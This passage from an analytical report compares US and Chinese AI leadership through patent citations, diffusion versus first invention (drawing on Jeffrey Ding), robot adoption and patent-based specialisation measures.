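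The results show that China and the United States have relied increasingly on each other's patents since about 2005, in AI and in other technologies, despite their growing political conflict. But the reliance is uneven in AI, where Chinese AI patents rely more on American patents than China's other patents do, and American AI patents rely less on Chinese patents than America's other patents do. The imbalance is greatest in fields based on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware.

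This fits the evidence from frontier models, where American companies lead Chinese ones by some months. It also means that a country can hold many patents and still depend on other countries' ideas. However, "American" patents here are those granted by the American patent office, where Canon, Samsung and Sony are among the top six holders of AI patents. Some of the knowledge that Chinese inventors take from these patents therefore comes from Japan and South Korea. Language may matter too, since American applicants and examiners probably find English documents more easily than Chinese ones.

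Chinese AI patents can be useful even when they depend on foreign ones, just as a company can make money by improving another's invention. The evidence on value and citations therefore weakens the claim that these patents are mostly worthless, but it does not show that China, with 74% of AI patent grants, is responsible for 74% of the world's progress in AI.

### Inventing first or spreading the technology

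People disagree about who leads in AI partly because they define leadership differently. One view is that the first country to invent an important technology gains the most from it, because it can earn high profits and set the terms for others before they catch up. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues instead, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing change the balance of power mainly by spreading across the whole economy, which takes decades. In this view, a broad supply of engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary industries matters most.

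Ding supports this with two historical cases. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread new methods of machine-based manufacturing more widely and became the leading economic power. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its success in electronics and computer chips. Patent indicators would have supported that forecast, because Japan was specialised in computer technology from 1974 to 1988 and the United States was not. Yet the United States later used computers more widely and grew faster.

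The case for inventing first is stronger in AI than in some earlier technologies. A model that can break into computer networks gives its owner an advantage before other industries have adopted it, and Kimi K3's low score suggests that followers can be much further behind in such abilities than in general ones. AI can also speed up AI research, so a lead of a few months could grow. However, open-weight models let companies everywhere use near-frontier AI at low cost. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing out to this cheaper alternative. The dispute is largely about whether a lead grows over time. The country that uses AI best will gain more than the one that invented it if followers keep catching up within months, but being first could be decisive if each advance makes the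 next one faster.

Evidence about how countries use AI is more limited than evidence about what they invent. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in the latest year with data, and the United States installed 34,200, according to The Next Web. But China has roughly eight times as many manufacturing workers, so installation rates per worker are similar, and many industrial robots use little or no AI.

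Fang and colleagues measure another kind of spread, the share of each country's AI patents that come from outside its ten original centres of AI invention. This share rose from 28% in 1981 to about 50% in 2023 in the United States, and from about 13% to 26% in China over a shorter period. By this measure, AI invention is still more concentrated in China, even though Fang and colleagues describe Chinese AI as more geographically diffuse. It has been spreading faster in China in recent years. These figures show where people invent AI and not where they use it.

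*What Does It Take to Be an AI Leader?*, from the Italian think tank Istituto Affari Internazionali, treats innovation, adoption, economic power, regulation and diplomacy as separate parts of leadership. On this view, a country such as Japan can lead in some respects without matching American or Chinese spending, for example by developing smaller, specialised models.

Specialisation in AI reflects invention, but it does not show who was first. Specialisation within AI comes closer to Ding's meaning of leadership, because it shows the industries for which a country's inventors are adapting AI. For example, a high RTA in medical technology within AI suggests that engineers are working on AI for hospitals, but it does not capture hospitals' use of AI bought from abroad.

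Relatedness density is also mainly relevant to the spread of AI, since it reflects how close AI is to a country's existing strengths. But it does not measure the supply of engineers, which Ding considers essential, or whether businesses buy what the engineers make.

Complexity fits the first view because countries score highest for mastering technologies that few others can master. A technology's complexity score tends to fall as it spreads to more countries, but according to Ding, that is when the technology begins to matter most.
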